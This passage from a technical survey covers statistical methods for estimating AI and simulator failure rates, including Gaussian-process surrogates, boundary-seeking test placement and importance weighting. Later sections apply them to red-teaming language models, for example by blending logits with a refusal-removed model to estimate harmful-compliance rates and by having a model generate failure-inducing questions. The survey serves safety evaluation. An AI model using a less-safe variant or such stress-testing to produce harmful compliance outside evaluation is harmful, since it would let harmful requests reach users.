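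Nobody observes w, so the posterior has no exact formula. Sauer and colleagues sample w by a method called elliptical slice sampling. At each step, they draw a random function from the prior and combine it with the current one:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\cos\gamma + w_{\text{prior}}\sin\gamma$$

where γ is a random angle. If the new function explains the data too poorly, they draw another angle from a narrower range around zero, which keeps w closer to its current value, and repeat until they accept one. They then calculate the IMSE, or its approximation with reference points, for each sampled w and average the results. In the warped space, tests in a stretched region are farther apart, so the uncertainty between them is greater and the rule puts more tests there.

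They compared this with a stationary GP on four problems, averaging over many repetitions.

| Problem | Inputs | Tests at start and end | Two-layer deep GP compared with stationary GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with two wavy parts and a flat one | 1 | 10 and 35 | Much lower error up to about 25 tests, slightly higher at 35 |
| Peak and dip in one corner | 2 | 10 and 80 | Similar error, but better calibrated predictions after about 35 tests |
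| Rocket booster, sideways force | 3 | 50 and 300 | Lower error |
| Drag on a satellite | 7 | 110 and 500 | Usually reached a 1% error, which the stationary GP did not |

The satellite result is the most impressive because an earlier study used 1,000 runs to reach a 1% error with a stationary GP, and only over part of the input space. On the booster problem, the treed GP was more accurate than the deep GP, but the "true" values in that test came from a treed GP, which gave the treed GP an advantage.

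Sauer and colleagues also fitted each booster surrogate to 300 randomly placed runs. The deep GPs did substantially worse with these than with 300 adaptively chosen runs, more than half of which they had placed below twice the speed of sound, where the response varies most. The stationary GP had spread its adaptive runs almost evenly, and it did about equally well with both sets. An evaluator who fits a deep GP to existing, evenly spread results should therefore expect a smaller benefit than from adaptively chosen ones.

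The extra flexibility can also fit noise. On the one-dimensional curve, this is why the two-layer model was no longer ahead after 35 tests, and a three-layer model was even less consistent between repetitions. The warp can also place distant regions close together. On the same curve, it put the two wavy parts near each other in the hidden layer, so tests of one reduced the uncertainty about the other, and the right-hand part received the fewest tests. This saves tests if the regions behave alike, but otherwise the error bars in the less-tested region will be too narrow.

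### Changing the variance or the length-scale

Wang and Joseph's own method, heteroskedastic rational kriging, leaves the inputs where they are and changes how far g can stray from its mean. (Kriging is another name for GP prediction, and heteroskedastic means having unequal variance.) The prior standard deviation at x is

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\nu}{c_0+\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,R(x,x_i)}$$

where R is an ordinary correlation function. The weights c₀, …, cₙ can't be negative, and their squares add up to 1. A large weight on test i lowers the prior variance around x_i. The posterior variance is then

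$$v_n(x) = \tau(x)^2\left[1-r(x)^\top R_n^{-1}r(x)\right]$$

where r(x) lists the correlations between x and the tested inputs, and R_n is the matrix of correlations between those inputs. The term in brackets is large in the gaps between tests, as with a stationary GP. The first factor makes gaps matter more where the function varies more.

Varying the prior standard deviation between regions has a fairly mild effect on placement. Suppose the kernel is squared exponential and two tests are two length-scales apart. Considering only those tests, the term in brackets is 0.35 at the midpoint. A test there leaves two smaller gaps, and the term is 0.03 at the midpoint of each. If the prior standard deviation is three times as large on the left as on the right, the variances on the left are nine times as large, so the maximum-variance rule halves the gaps on the left first. This reduces the variance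 at the midpoints there to 9 × 0.03 = 0.27 in units of the right-hand prior variance, below the 0.35 on the right, so the next tests go to the right. Tripling the standard deviation therefore makes tests only about twice as dense.

The ratio was similar for the oscillator. After five initial tests, the method put four of the next ten in the first quarter of the range, while a nearly stationary version put two there. In a longer comparison, with 10 initial tests and 25 more, the method's error was lower than a stationary GP's and eventually lower than a deep GP's.

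Estimating n + 1 weights from n results could overfit. Wang and Joseph reduce this risk by first fitting a simpler version, in which the weights have an exact formula. They keep its length-scales and use its weights as the starting point for a maximum-likelihood search. The search is fast because it needs only one matrix inverse. For designs of up to 200 tests, fitting took slightly longer than for a stationary GP but was over a thousand times faster than for the deep GP.

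The new method was more accurate than the stationary GP in almost all cases on five test functions with four to eight inputs, each starting with ten tests per input. Wang and Joseph ran the deep GP for only a few steps on these functions because it was slow and performed poorly. They also tried a task that resembles choosing from a list of prompts. The goal was to predict the energy needed to turn each of 815 molecules into a gas, using five numerical features per molecule. Each method started with 80 molecules and chose 55 more to learn from. The new method's predictions for the remaining molecules were better than those of either alternative.

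Wang and Joseph also used the rocket booster, with 30 initial tests and 40 more. Their method clearly beat the stationary GP, but the deep GP did not. Sauer and colleagues had found an advantage for the deep GP with up to 300 tests. The number of tests may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies modelled different forces on the booster, and Wang and Joseph suspect that their deep GP's parameters were poorly estimated. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a deep GP needs more tests than their simpler method to improve on a stationary GP.

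The method changes the size of the variation but not its length-scale, so it can't distinguish a region where g swings quickly between 0% and 20% from one where g swings slowly over the same range. The published formulas also have no noise term, so the curve passes exactly through every result. An evaluator would have to add a noise term before using the method on pass/fail runs.

The Gibbs kernel changes the length-scale instead. For one setting, it is

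$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}\right)$$

If ℓ is the same everywhere, this is the squared exponential kernel. For two inputs 0.1 apart, the correlation is 0.95 if both length-scales are 0.3, and 0.14 if both are 0.05. If one is 0.3 and the other is 0.05, the correlation is 0.51.

Soldát and Šmídl (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators*, tried this kernel on problems with budgets of about 100 simulations. They treat the length-scales at the tested inputs as unknown parameters and use additional GPs to predict them elsewhere. Each test adds one length-scale per setting, so 200 tests with four settings would require 800. They stopped the runs with this kernel early because they took too much computation.

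Their main finding suggests an easier option. When they estimated the unknown parameters of simulators, efficiency often depended most on which quantity the surrogate predicted. A suitable transformation can make an uneven surface smooth, and a logistic link sometimes does this for failure rates. If g follows a logistic curve that rises from 1% at temperature 0.7 to 99% at 0.8, it looks flat, then steep, then flat again, but on the latent scale it is a straight line. The link helps less if g is flat at 2% and then jumps to a flat 80%, because the latent function still has a step.

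### Tests that differ in accuracy and cost

Some simulators can run at different levels of accuracy. An engineer who simulates the stress on a turbine blade divides the blade into small elements, and smaller elements give a more accurate answer but take longer. Boutelet and Sung (2025), in *Active Learning with Adaptive Non-Stationary Kernel for Continuous-Fidelity Surrogate Models*, choose the input x and the element size t together. They write the output as

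$$y(x,t) = \varphi(x) + \delta(x,t)$$

where φ is the exact answer and δ is the error from using elements of size t. Both have GP priors. For a single accuracy setting, the part of the error's covariance that depends on t is

$$K(t,t') = \frac a2\left[t^{\,l}+t'^{\,l}-\left|t^{\,l/2\gamma}-t'^{\,l/2\gamma}\right|^{2\gamma}\right]$$

This kernel is non-stationary because the variance, a·tˡ, shrinks to zero as t does. Boutelet and Sung take l from numerical theory. It is 4 for element size in their examples, so halving the element size divides the error's standard deviation by four. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, describes whether successive refinements tend to keep moving the answer in the same direction (near 1) or to reverse each other (near 0). Boutelet and Sung estimate γ and the kernel's other free parameters by maximum likelihood.

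Only the exact answer matters in the end, so they calculate the IMSE at t = 0. Without an adjustment for cost, the rule would favour the most accurate tests. They divide the gain by the cost C(t) and choose the test with the highest ratio:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IMSE}_n-\mathrm{IMSE}_{n+1}(x,t)}{C(t)}$$

The same ratio applies when tests are equally accurate but take different amounts of time. Suppose a five-hour agent run would lower the IMSE by 0.0020 and a two-hour run on another input would lower it by 0.0010. The gains per hour are 0.0004 and 0.0005, so the rule picks the shorter run. With five hours left, only two short runs fit, and choosing them is a mistake if their combined gain is less than 0.0020. Boutelet and Sung mention subtracting a penalty for resource use instead, but the evaluator then has to choose the size of the penalty.

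In the artificial tests, the budget was 128 units, enough for 8 of the most accurate runs or 128 of the least accurate. The initial design used half the budget, and adaptive placement used the rest. Adaptive placement was often better than planning every run in advance, and seldom worse. It also improved predictions for the turbine blade. There, a surrogate restricted to one element size did not always improve with smaller elements, because the budget then covered fewer runs.

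An agent run with a short time limit can't always be treated as a less accurate version of a full run, because the kernel assumes that the error shrinks steadily as accuracy improves. That assumption is well established for many engineering calculations, but an agent that does something harmful only in its fourth hour would pass every three-hour test, and those results would not indicate how much the failure rate rises later.

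### A hypothetical refusal rate

The experiments above all used simulators, artificial functions or molecular data. None tested a non-stationary surrogate on a language model, so the following example is hypothetical.

Suppose a developer varies four settings, each scaled from 0 to 1 with usage spread evenly. The model refuses 98% of harmful requests when the context window is at most 95% full and 20% when it is fuller. The other three settings make no difference. If a failure means not refusing, g is 2% over 95% of the space and 80% in the remaining 5%, so S is 5.9%. The table shows the standard error of S for three ways of placing 200 single runs.

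| Placement | Runs with the window over 95% full | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 on average | 1.67 points |
| Latin hypercube | Exactly 10 | 1.15 points |
| Best split if the developer already knows both failure rates and where they change | 26 | 1.08 points |

The Latin hypercube gets most of the available improvement without using any test results. Even a perfect non-stationary surrogate could lower the standard error by only another 0.07 points, so a developer who needs only S has little reason to use such a surrogate here. The Latin hypercube's advantage would be smaller if failures depended on a combination of settings, because it spreads tests evenly only along each setting separately.

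Knowing where the refusal rate drops is much more useful for a map. If the developer spreads the first 100 runs evenly, about five will have the window over 95% full, and about four of those will fail. The developer can then use the other 100 runs where the window is 90% to 100% full, to find where the drop begins. With a stationary GP, only about ten of those runs would go there.

A small budget may provide too little data to find the drop. A 20-run Latin hypercube includes one run with the window over 95% full. There is a 54% chance that only this run fails. There is a 14% chance that no run fails, which leaves a flexible surrogate with no data to distinguish one region from another. In the remaining 32% of cases, at least one failure occurs elsewhere by chance, and the surrogate may concentrate later tests around it.

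Rerunning each failed input before fitting a flexible surrogate would catch most of these false leads. A second run fails 80% of the time where the window is nearly full, and 2% of the time elsewhere. Because so few inputs fail, this takes only a few extra runs.

The treed GP needed about 50 tests to learn its splits when the interesting region covered a quarter of the space, which is about 12 tests inside the region if they are evenly spread. A region covering a twentieth of the space would need about 250 evenly spread tests to contain as many. This comparison is rough because pass/fail results are noisier than that experiment's, and a drop from 98% to 20% is unusually large. But it suggests that a developer with 200 runs and no idea where the steep region lies should start with a stationary surrogate and an even design, and switch only if repeated runs confirm that failures are concentrated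 in one place.

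## Failure boundaries and rare failures

In some evaluations, each test gives a score, and the model fails if the score crosses a threshold. For example, a grader might rate the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1, and the evaluator might count anything above 0.5 as a failure. If an input always gets the same score f(x), then g(x) is 1 where f(x) exceeds the threshold λ and 0 everywhere else, so the overall failure rate is

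$$S = \int \mathbf 1\{f(x)>\lambda\}\,p(x)\,dx$$

An error in a predicted score now affects S only if it puts the input on the wrong side of the threshold. Predicting 0.1 for an input that scores 0.3 doesn't change S, but predicting 0.49 for one that scores 0.51 counts a failure as a pass.

### Boundary-seeking rules

Under a Gaussian process, the probability that input x fails is

$$q(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_n(x)-\lambda}{\sqrt{v_n(x)}}\right)$$

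Classification entropy measures how uncertain the surrogate is about whether x passes or fails:

$$H(x) = -q(x)\log q(x) - (1-q(x))\log(1-q(x))$$

It is close to zero when the answer is nearly certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when q(x) is one half.

Choosing the input with the highest entropy has a drawback. The table compares three inputs with a threshold of 0.5, and its last column shows another measure, expected feasibility.

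| Input | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Probability of failure | Entropy | Expected feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.62 | 0.114 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.11 | 0.076 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.012 |

The maximum-variance rule would test B, which almost certainly passes. The maximum-entropy rule would test C because its prediction is exactly at the threshold, even though its score is already known to within about 0.02. Always testing the highest-entropy point therefore tends to cluster tests on parts of the boundary that are already located. Booth and Renganathan use search methods that avoid this. With an ordinary GP, they start at the highest-entropy point in a small Latin hypercube and climb to the nearest peak in entropy, which may not be the highest one. With a deep GP, they choose among candidates that no other candidate beats on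 both entropy and uncertainty.

Expected feasibility deals with the problem in the formula itself. Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, describe it as targeting inputs whose predicted score is close to the threshold relative to the standard deviation. The usual version is

$$\mathrm{EF}(x) = E\Big[\max\big(0,\; 2\sqrt{v_n(x)} - |f(x)-\lambda|\big)\Big]$$

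For an input predicted to be exactly at the threshold, this equals 1.22 standard deviations, so it favours the parts of the boundary that are still uncertain. In the table, it picks A.

Both measures consider only the uncertainty at the input itself. Stepwise uncertainty reduction also counts what a test would reveal about other inputs, as the IMSE rule does for a map. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, use a version based on q(x)(1 − q(x)), which is the variance of the pass/fail answer at x. They choose the test t that is expected to leave the smallest average variance:

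$$J(t) = \int E\big[\,q_{n+1}(x)\,(1-q_{n+1}(x)) \;\big|\; \text{test at } t\,\big]\;p(x)\,dx$$

The expectation is over the possible results of the test, and a GP gives an exact formula for it. The variance of an average is never more than the average of the variances, so J(t) is an upper limit on the expected remaining variance of S. Calculating that variance directly would require every pair of inputs, or about 2 billion pairs for the 44,911 inputs in the main experiment.

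All of these rules depend on the results so far, because q(x) depends on the predicted score. They can therefore concentrate tests near a boundary, which IMSE with a fixed kernel cannot do, but they can also concentrate on one boundary and miss another. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a function of two inputs with two separate square failure regions and a budget of 90 tests.

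| Rule | Tests that failed | Error relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore uncertain inputs | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Sample the predicted failure region | 71% | 22% |
| Take turns among all three | 30% | 4% |

Refining the boundary alone gave an almost useless estimate. Exploration alone was nearly as accurate as combining the two, so the main advantage of combining them was finding many more failures.

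Prim, Quinlan and colleagues (2026) separate exploration from refinement differently in *Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments*. They look for an input at which several simulators all hit their target values. Their procedure explores unless some input has a high enough chance of hitting every target, and it stops after too many exploratory tests in a row without progress. A similar stopping rule would help an evaluator whose model might have no failure region.

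### The two-stage design

Booth and Renganathan's design detects when the boundary search has stopped improving the estimate of S, and then spends the rest of the budget differently:

1. Draw a very large sample of M inputs from p(x), often tens of millions, without running the simulator on them.
2. Run the simulator on a small Latin hypercube, then choose further tests with a boundary-seeking rule.
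3. After every tenth test, estimate S as the fraction of the large sample that the surrogate predicts will fail.
4. Stop searching when two successive changes in this estimate are each smaller than one standard error, √(Ŝ(1 − Ŝ)/M).
5. Spend the remaining budget on the inputs in the large sample with the highest entropy.
6. Refit the surrogate and combine the real outcomes with its predictions.

If U is the set of inputs tested in step 5, the final estimate is

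$$\hat S = \frac1M\left[\sum_{x_i\in U}\mathbf 1\{f(x_i)>\lambda\} + \sum_{x_i\notin U}\mathbf 1\{m_n(x_i)>\lambda\}\right]$$

The large sample has to stay the same throughout, because a new one would change the estimate even if the surrogate had not changed. The stopping rule also requires at least ten observed failures. Otherwise, the search could end at the start, when the surrogate predicts no failures and the estimate stays at zero.

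The rule is strict for Herbie, one of their test functions. About 2,600 of the 35 million sampled inputs fail, and one standard error is about 51 failures, so the search ends when the predicted number of failures has changed by less than 51 twice in a row. In one example this happened after 100 tests, with 50 left. Replacing 50 predictions with real outcomes can directly change the estimate by only 2%, so any larger correction has to come from refitting the surrogate. Booth and Renganathan acknowledge that for a deterministic function, the final estimate is just the average prediction of a surrogate with better-placed training data.

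The standard error in step 4 measures only the chance variation from drawing M inputs, not how many of them the surrogate misclassifies. If the search has missed a whole failure region, the estimate will stabilize just as it would if the surrogate were right.

Sorokin and Rao address this by deriving credible intervals from the surrogate's probability of misclassifying each input. A simple version takes two steps. Let ε be that probability averaged over usage:

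$$\varepsilon = \int \min\big(q(x),\,1-q(x)\big)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The expected error in S is at most ε, because errors in opposite directions can only cancel. By Markov's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that the error exceeds 20ε. The resulting interval, S ± 20ε, can be very wide relative to the failure rate when failures are rare. If the surrogate misclassifies one input in 100,000 on average, 20ε is 0.02 percentage points, twice a failure rate of 0.01%. The interval also assumes that the GP's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

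### Results on test functions and an aircraft wing

Booth and Renganathan compared methods on four test functions, with 30 repetitions each. They used a deep GP for Plateau, which has flat regions separated by a steep drop, and an ordinary GP for the others.

| Function | Inputs | True failure probability | Initial tests | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | 2 | 0.000075 | 20 | 150 |
| Ishigami | 3 | 0.00019 | 50 | 300 |
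| Hartmann | 6 | 0.000010 | 100 | 600 |
| Plateau | 4 | 0.00043 | 30 | 200 |

Random sampling would usually find no failures with these budgets. The two-stage design was more accurate than spending the whole budget on the boundary search and estimating S from the surrogate alone on every function except Herbie, where the two did about equally well. Choosing the final tests by entropy usually gave similar results to choosing the inputs with predicted scores closest to the threshold, but the worst estimates were better with entropy.

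The other main alternative, importance sampling, fits a distribution to the inputs that the surrogate predicts will fail, draws the remaining tests from it, and reweights the outcomes to correct for the unequal sampling. Its estimates were centred near the true values but varied more than those of any other method, partly because the test budgets were small. Sorokin and Rao note that such methods typically need a separate set of runs for the final estimate, because reusing the earlier ones would introduce bias. The original work on this form of importance sampling used between 100 and 100,000 runs for that stage, and its results kept improving as the number grew. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using importance sampling with a few dozen final tests, but not against using it with thousands.

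Booth and Renganathan also tried choosing every test, including the first ones, from the large random sample. They could not get reasonable results, because nearly all the initial inputs were in ordinary, safe regions and the surrogate never recovered. For rare failures, an evaluator should therefore spread the initial tests over the whole input space, including parts that users seldom reach.

They then applied the design to a simulation of air flowing around a wing, which had seven inputs and took about half an hour per run. They used a deep GP and a budget of 500 runs. A failure was a lift-to-drag ratio below 3. In two separate attempts, the boundary search stopped after 180 and 160 runs, and the final estimates were 0.000337 and 0.000343. Random sampling would need about 290,000 runs to get within 10% of a rate that low. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the true rate, and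 two attempts with the same kind of surrogate could share the same error.

These results may not carry over to language models. All the simulators are deterministic, and none of the test functions has more than six inputs. Booth and Renganathan warn that the final estimate should not use noisy outcomes directly. If a model's score varies between runs, one passing run does not show that the input is on the safe side of the boundary.

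The evaluator could instead define the boundary by the failure probability g(x), but the share of usage beyond it is not the same as S. In the first section's temperature example, 2.1% of usage lies beyond a 50% threshold, while S is 2.9%.

### Autonomous systems and cheaper simulations

Moss and colleagues applied their combination of three rules to a neural network that detects runways from an aircraft's camera. The two inputs were the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, and a test failed if the network did not detect the runway. Of 999 simulated tests, 571 (57%) failed. The estimated failure rate under normal flying conditions was only 0.58%, because most of the failures happened at unusual distances or angles.

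To get this estimate, they used the surrogate to classify 250,000 grid points across the input space and weighted each point by how often it would occur. They describe this as importance sampling, but all the outcomes in the calculation are predictions, so the weights do not correct for the surrogate's errors. On three artificial functions with known failure rates, the same method was within 1% of the true rate after 999 tests. The runway detector's true rate is unknown, and a random sample of 999 tests would allow only a rough check, with a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points.

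For systems that behave randomly, they reweight real outcomes instead. They tried this on a simulated agent that has to find its position and then stop, and that fails about 0.04% of the time. Their rules produced failures in 9% of tests, and the estimate stabilized sooner than under random sampling. However, this problem had only one input, and the comparison used about 25,000 tests.

Sinha and colleagues, at the self-driving car company Waymo, studied a larger problem, with 44,911 recorded stretches of driving and 32 simulated continuations of each. They based each stretch's score on how close the car came to a collision across the continuations, and set the threshold so that 1% of stretches failed.

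They also allowed a smaller test that used only 5 of the 32 continuations and cost 5/32 as much as the full test. As in Boutelet and Sung's method for engineering simulations, the surrogate treats the smaller test's result as the full score plus an error, and the acquisition rule divides the benefit of each test by its cost. Here the benefit is the expected fall in average pass/fail variance. The rule chooses both which stretch to test and which of the two tests to use.

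The experiment began with random tests that used as many resources as 20 full ones, followed by two batches that each used as many as 15. Sinha and colleagues then drew about 2,250 stretches for full tests, favouring those that the surrogate predicted were likely to fail, and reweighted the results to estimate the failure rate. The table shows the share of all failing stretches that this second sample contained, and the standard error as a percentage of the true rate.

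| Tests used to train the surrogate | Share of failures found | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests, random placement | 37% | 24% |
| Full tests, adaptive placement | 39% | 10% |
| Cheap and full tests, random placement | 46% | 12% |
| Cheap and full tests, adaptive placement | 51% | 9% |

Adding cheap tests increased the share of failures found by 9 to 12 percentage points, while adaptive placement increased it by only 2 to 5. Placement seems to have mattered more for the accuracy of the estimated rate, although the 24% figure is very uncertain.

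Sinha and colleagues report a variance 15 times smaller than that of their random baseline, which assigned random scores to the stretches and had a relative standard error of 37%. By the formula for random sampling, drawing 2,250 stretches with equal probability would have given a relative standard error of 21%. Their variance was about five times smaller than that method's would have been. This is still a large reduction, but it applies when thousands of full tests are run, not just the 50 that trained the surrogate.

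An AI evaluator could use the same approach by running some prompts five times and others 32 times, or by combining an automated grader with a human one. But the surrogate needs a graded score, and Sinha and colleagues list purely pass/fail results as a limitation.

### Finding failures without estimating their rate

To find failures, Huang and colleagues use a rule that considers only inputs whose scores could plausibly exceed the threshold according to ProEval's surrogate, and picks the most uncertain of them:

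$$a(x) = \begin{cases} v_n(x) & \text{if } m_n(x)+\beta\sqrt{v_n(x)} \ge \lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number β controls how easily an input qualifies as a candidate under the rule. With β = 0, an input qualifies only if it has at least a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold.

On StrategyQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the questions that the rule selected and 17% of those selected at random. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the figures were 30% and 7%. Only the figures from random selection estimate the model's failure rate, so an evaluator who reported 48% for StrategyQA would overstate the rate almost threefold.

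The selected failures do set a lower limit on the failure rate over a fixed list of questions. For example, finding 30 failures in a list of 1,319 questions means the model fails on at least 2.3% of them. If the true rate is 7%, this limit is correct but not very informative.

Huang and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, write new questions based on ones that the surrogate predicted would cause failures. This produced failures on 40% of StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 30% when Gemini 3 Pro had no examples. For maths, the figures were 28% and 7%. Guidance did not always help, as a third method, which also varied the topic, found failures on only 26% of StrategyQA-style questions when it used raw prompt features. These percentages are even less suitable as estimates of a failure rate, because we don't know how often the new questions would occur in real use.

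In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) aim to find as many serious failures as possible with a small number of agent runs. Each scenario has a fixed impact score from 1 (looking up information) to 5 (an action that can't be undone), and a failure counts for that many points.

The method is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard way to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs (a bandit problem). It keeps a Beta distribution for each scenario's failure probability. Before every run, it draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact score, and picks the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few runs has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is run again. A logistic regression on features of the task, such as whether it involves a payment, provides a starting estimate, which is given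 the same weight as two runs.

A test of the method replayed 824 stored runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios. With 50 runs, the method earned 86% of the points that a perfect choice of runs would have earned, compared with 25% when runs were spread evenly. A simpler rule, which usually picked the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, earned 82%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using impact and past results, not from the details of Thompson sampling.

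The reported cost figures imply that about 22 of the 50 evenly spread runs failed, compared with about 44 of the 50 adaptive ones. Failures averaged 2.9 points in the evenly spread runs and 4.9 in the adaptive ones, so the adaptive method found roughly twice as many failures, and they were more serious on average. The evenly spread runs imply a failure rate of about 43%, so this experiment provides little evidence about how well the method finds rare failures.

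Repeated failures of the same scenario also earn full points. Each scenario had 6 to 17 stored runs, so a high score could come from a few scenarios. With only 50 runs, the method leaves at least 20 of the 70 scenarios untested, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario with few runs as safe.

### Failures that are rare on every prompt

Choosing inputs cannot help much if the model fails once in 100,000 runs on every prompt. Some recent methods instead change how the model generates its outputs.

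One option is importance sampling over outputs. The evaluator takes a version of the model that fails more often, generates N outputs from it on the same prompt, and weights each failure by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce that output:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\{o_i \text{ is a failure}\}\;\frac{P(o_i\mid x)}{Q(o_i\mid x)}$$

Here P is the original model's probability of the whole output and Q is the other model's. The estimate is right on average as long as the other model can produce every failure the original can. Pernice and Aranguri report that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, another 2026 paper, needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs with this method than with ordinary sampling.

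Long outputs make the weights unstable because each weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 200 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 4.2, so weights 70 times larger or smaller than the typical weight are common, and a few outputs can dominate the estimate.

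Pernice and Aranguri avoid the weights by extrapolating. They studied how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests, using a second version of the model with its tendency to refuse removed. At every token, they blend the two models' logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token:

$$\text{logits}_\alpha = \alpha\,\text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{less safe}}$$

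At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in α when the rate is below 50%. Their method starts near the original model and lowers α in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until the model complies at least half the time. It then moves back towards the original model with more runs at each step, and stops when the model doesn't comply in any of them. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the rates and extends it to α = 1.

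For example, if the blended model complies in 30% of runs at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.7, the line predicts a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for the original model. This prediction is sensitive to chance. If the true rate at α = 0.7 is 3%, 100 runs have almost a one-in-five chance of producing at most one compliant response, and about the same chance of producing five or more. One response would change the prediction to about 1 in 16,000, and five would change it to about 1 in 300. Fitting the line to more than two values of α reduces this error, but the result would still be biased if the true relationship is curved.

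The test used prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, that had produced no compliance in 100 runs of the original model. The task was to distinguish prompts that produced at least one compliant response in 100,000 runs from those that produced none. Extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling.

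This measures whether the method ranks prompts correctly, not whether its rates are accurate. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would stay the same, but the estimate of S would also be ten times too high. The test covers only one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri caution that the straight-line relationship may not hold elsewhere. To use the method, an evaluator needs a less safe version of the model and access to the logits of both, which outside testers often lack.

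These methods reduce the compute needed to measure a very small g(x) on one prompt, while input placement determines which prompts to measure. An evaluator could combine the two by using extrapolation to estimate g(x) on a few prompts, then fitting a GP to the logarithms of those estimates. The GP would then predict rates for the remaining prompts, if prompts with similar features have similar rates.

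The number of runs needed is still high for agents. If compliance reaches 50% only at α = 0.5, finding a starting point takes 100 runs on a single prompt, before the runs used to fit the line. That is manageable for short replies from a small model, but it would use half of a 200-run budget for an agent.

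## Estimates that hold when the surrogate is wrong

A Gaussian process's estimate of the overall failure rate S, and its error bar, are only as reliable as its prior. The prior can be badly wrong, as it was when ProEval's estimate of Gemma 3 12B's error rate was off by 30 percentage points. If the surrogate chose the tests, an evaluator can't fix this by reporting the fraction of tests that failed instead.

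Suppose 90% of a chatbot's usage is ordinary messages, on which it fails 1% of the time. The other 10% is questions about drug combinations, on which it fails 40% of the time. S is then 4.9%. If an adaptive rule puts 71 of 200 tests on drug combinations, about 30 tests will fail, or 15%. Running more tests in the same proportions would not bring this figure closer to 4.9%.

Survey statisticians solve this problem by choosing inputs at random with known, unequal probabilities and correcting for those probabilities afterwards. They call the resulting estimator design-based. The surrogate can still set the probabilities, but a bad surrogate makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

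### Importance weighting

Let q(x) be the probability of picking input x on each draw. The evaluator draws n inputs from q, runs the model once on each, records y as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and calculates

$$\hat S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i$$

The weight p/q corrects for the difference between usage and testing. If the evaluator tests an input four times as often as users send it, each result on that input gets a weight of 1/4. The average of each term is ∫ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · g(x) dx, which equals S because q cancels.

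This works only if q(x) is above zero wherever users could encounter a failure. Most acquisition rules in earlier sections violate this condition because they always pick the input with the best score. Every other input then has probability zero, and no weighting can correct the estimate. An evaluator who wants a design-based estimate has to turn the scores into probabilities and sample inputs with those probabilities.

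For pass/fail results, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat S] = \frac1n\left[\int \frac{p(x)^2\,g(x)}{q(x)}\,dx - S^2\right]$$

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√g(x). In the chatbot example, that puts 41% of the draws on drug combinations and gives a standard error of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for random sampling. The evaluator doesn't know g, so the surrogate's prediction takes its place.

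Suppose the surrogate wrongly predicts that drug combinations are safe, so they get only 1% of the draws. The estimate is still right on average over repeated runs, but its standard error is 4.5 points, so a single run could be far off. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 tests involves a drug combination, in which case the estimate will be about 0.9%, with a small error bar.

The usual protection is to draw a fixed share τ of the tests from the usage distribution, whatever the surrogate predicts. No weight can then exceed 1/τ. With τ = 0.5, the standard error under the bad surrogate falls from 4.5 points to 2.0, and no surrogate could raise it above 2.2. Under an ideal surrogate, the same precaution raises the standard error only from 1.03 points to 1.10.

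### Sampling without replacement

If the inputs are a fixed list of N equally likely prompts, an evaluator estimating S will usually want to test each prompt at most once. Removing prompts after testing them changes the probabilities at every draw, so the weights have to change too. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this correction. Let q_m be the probability with which the evaluator picked the m-th prompt from those still on the list. Then

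$$\hat S_{\text{LURE}} = \frac1n\sum_{m=1}^n v_m\,y_m, \qquad v_m = 1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Before draw m, N − m + 1 prompts remain. If they are all equally likely to be drawn, the fraction in brackets is 1, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average. The weights are also 1 if the evaluator tests the whole list, since there is nothing left to correct for.

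With 200 tests on a list of 1,000 prompts, a prompt picked at five times the equal-chance probability gets a weight of 0.36 on the first draw and 0.20 on the last, while one picked at a fifth of the equal-chance probability gets 4.2 and 5.0. The early weights are closer to 1 because the early results are already known by the time of the later draws, which are used only to estimate the rest of the list.

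### Dividing the tests between groups

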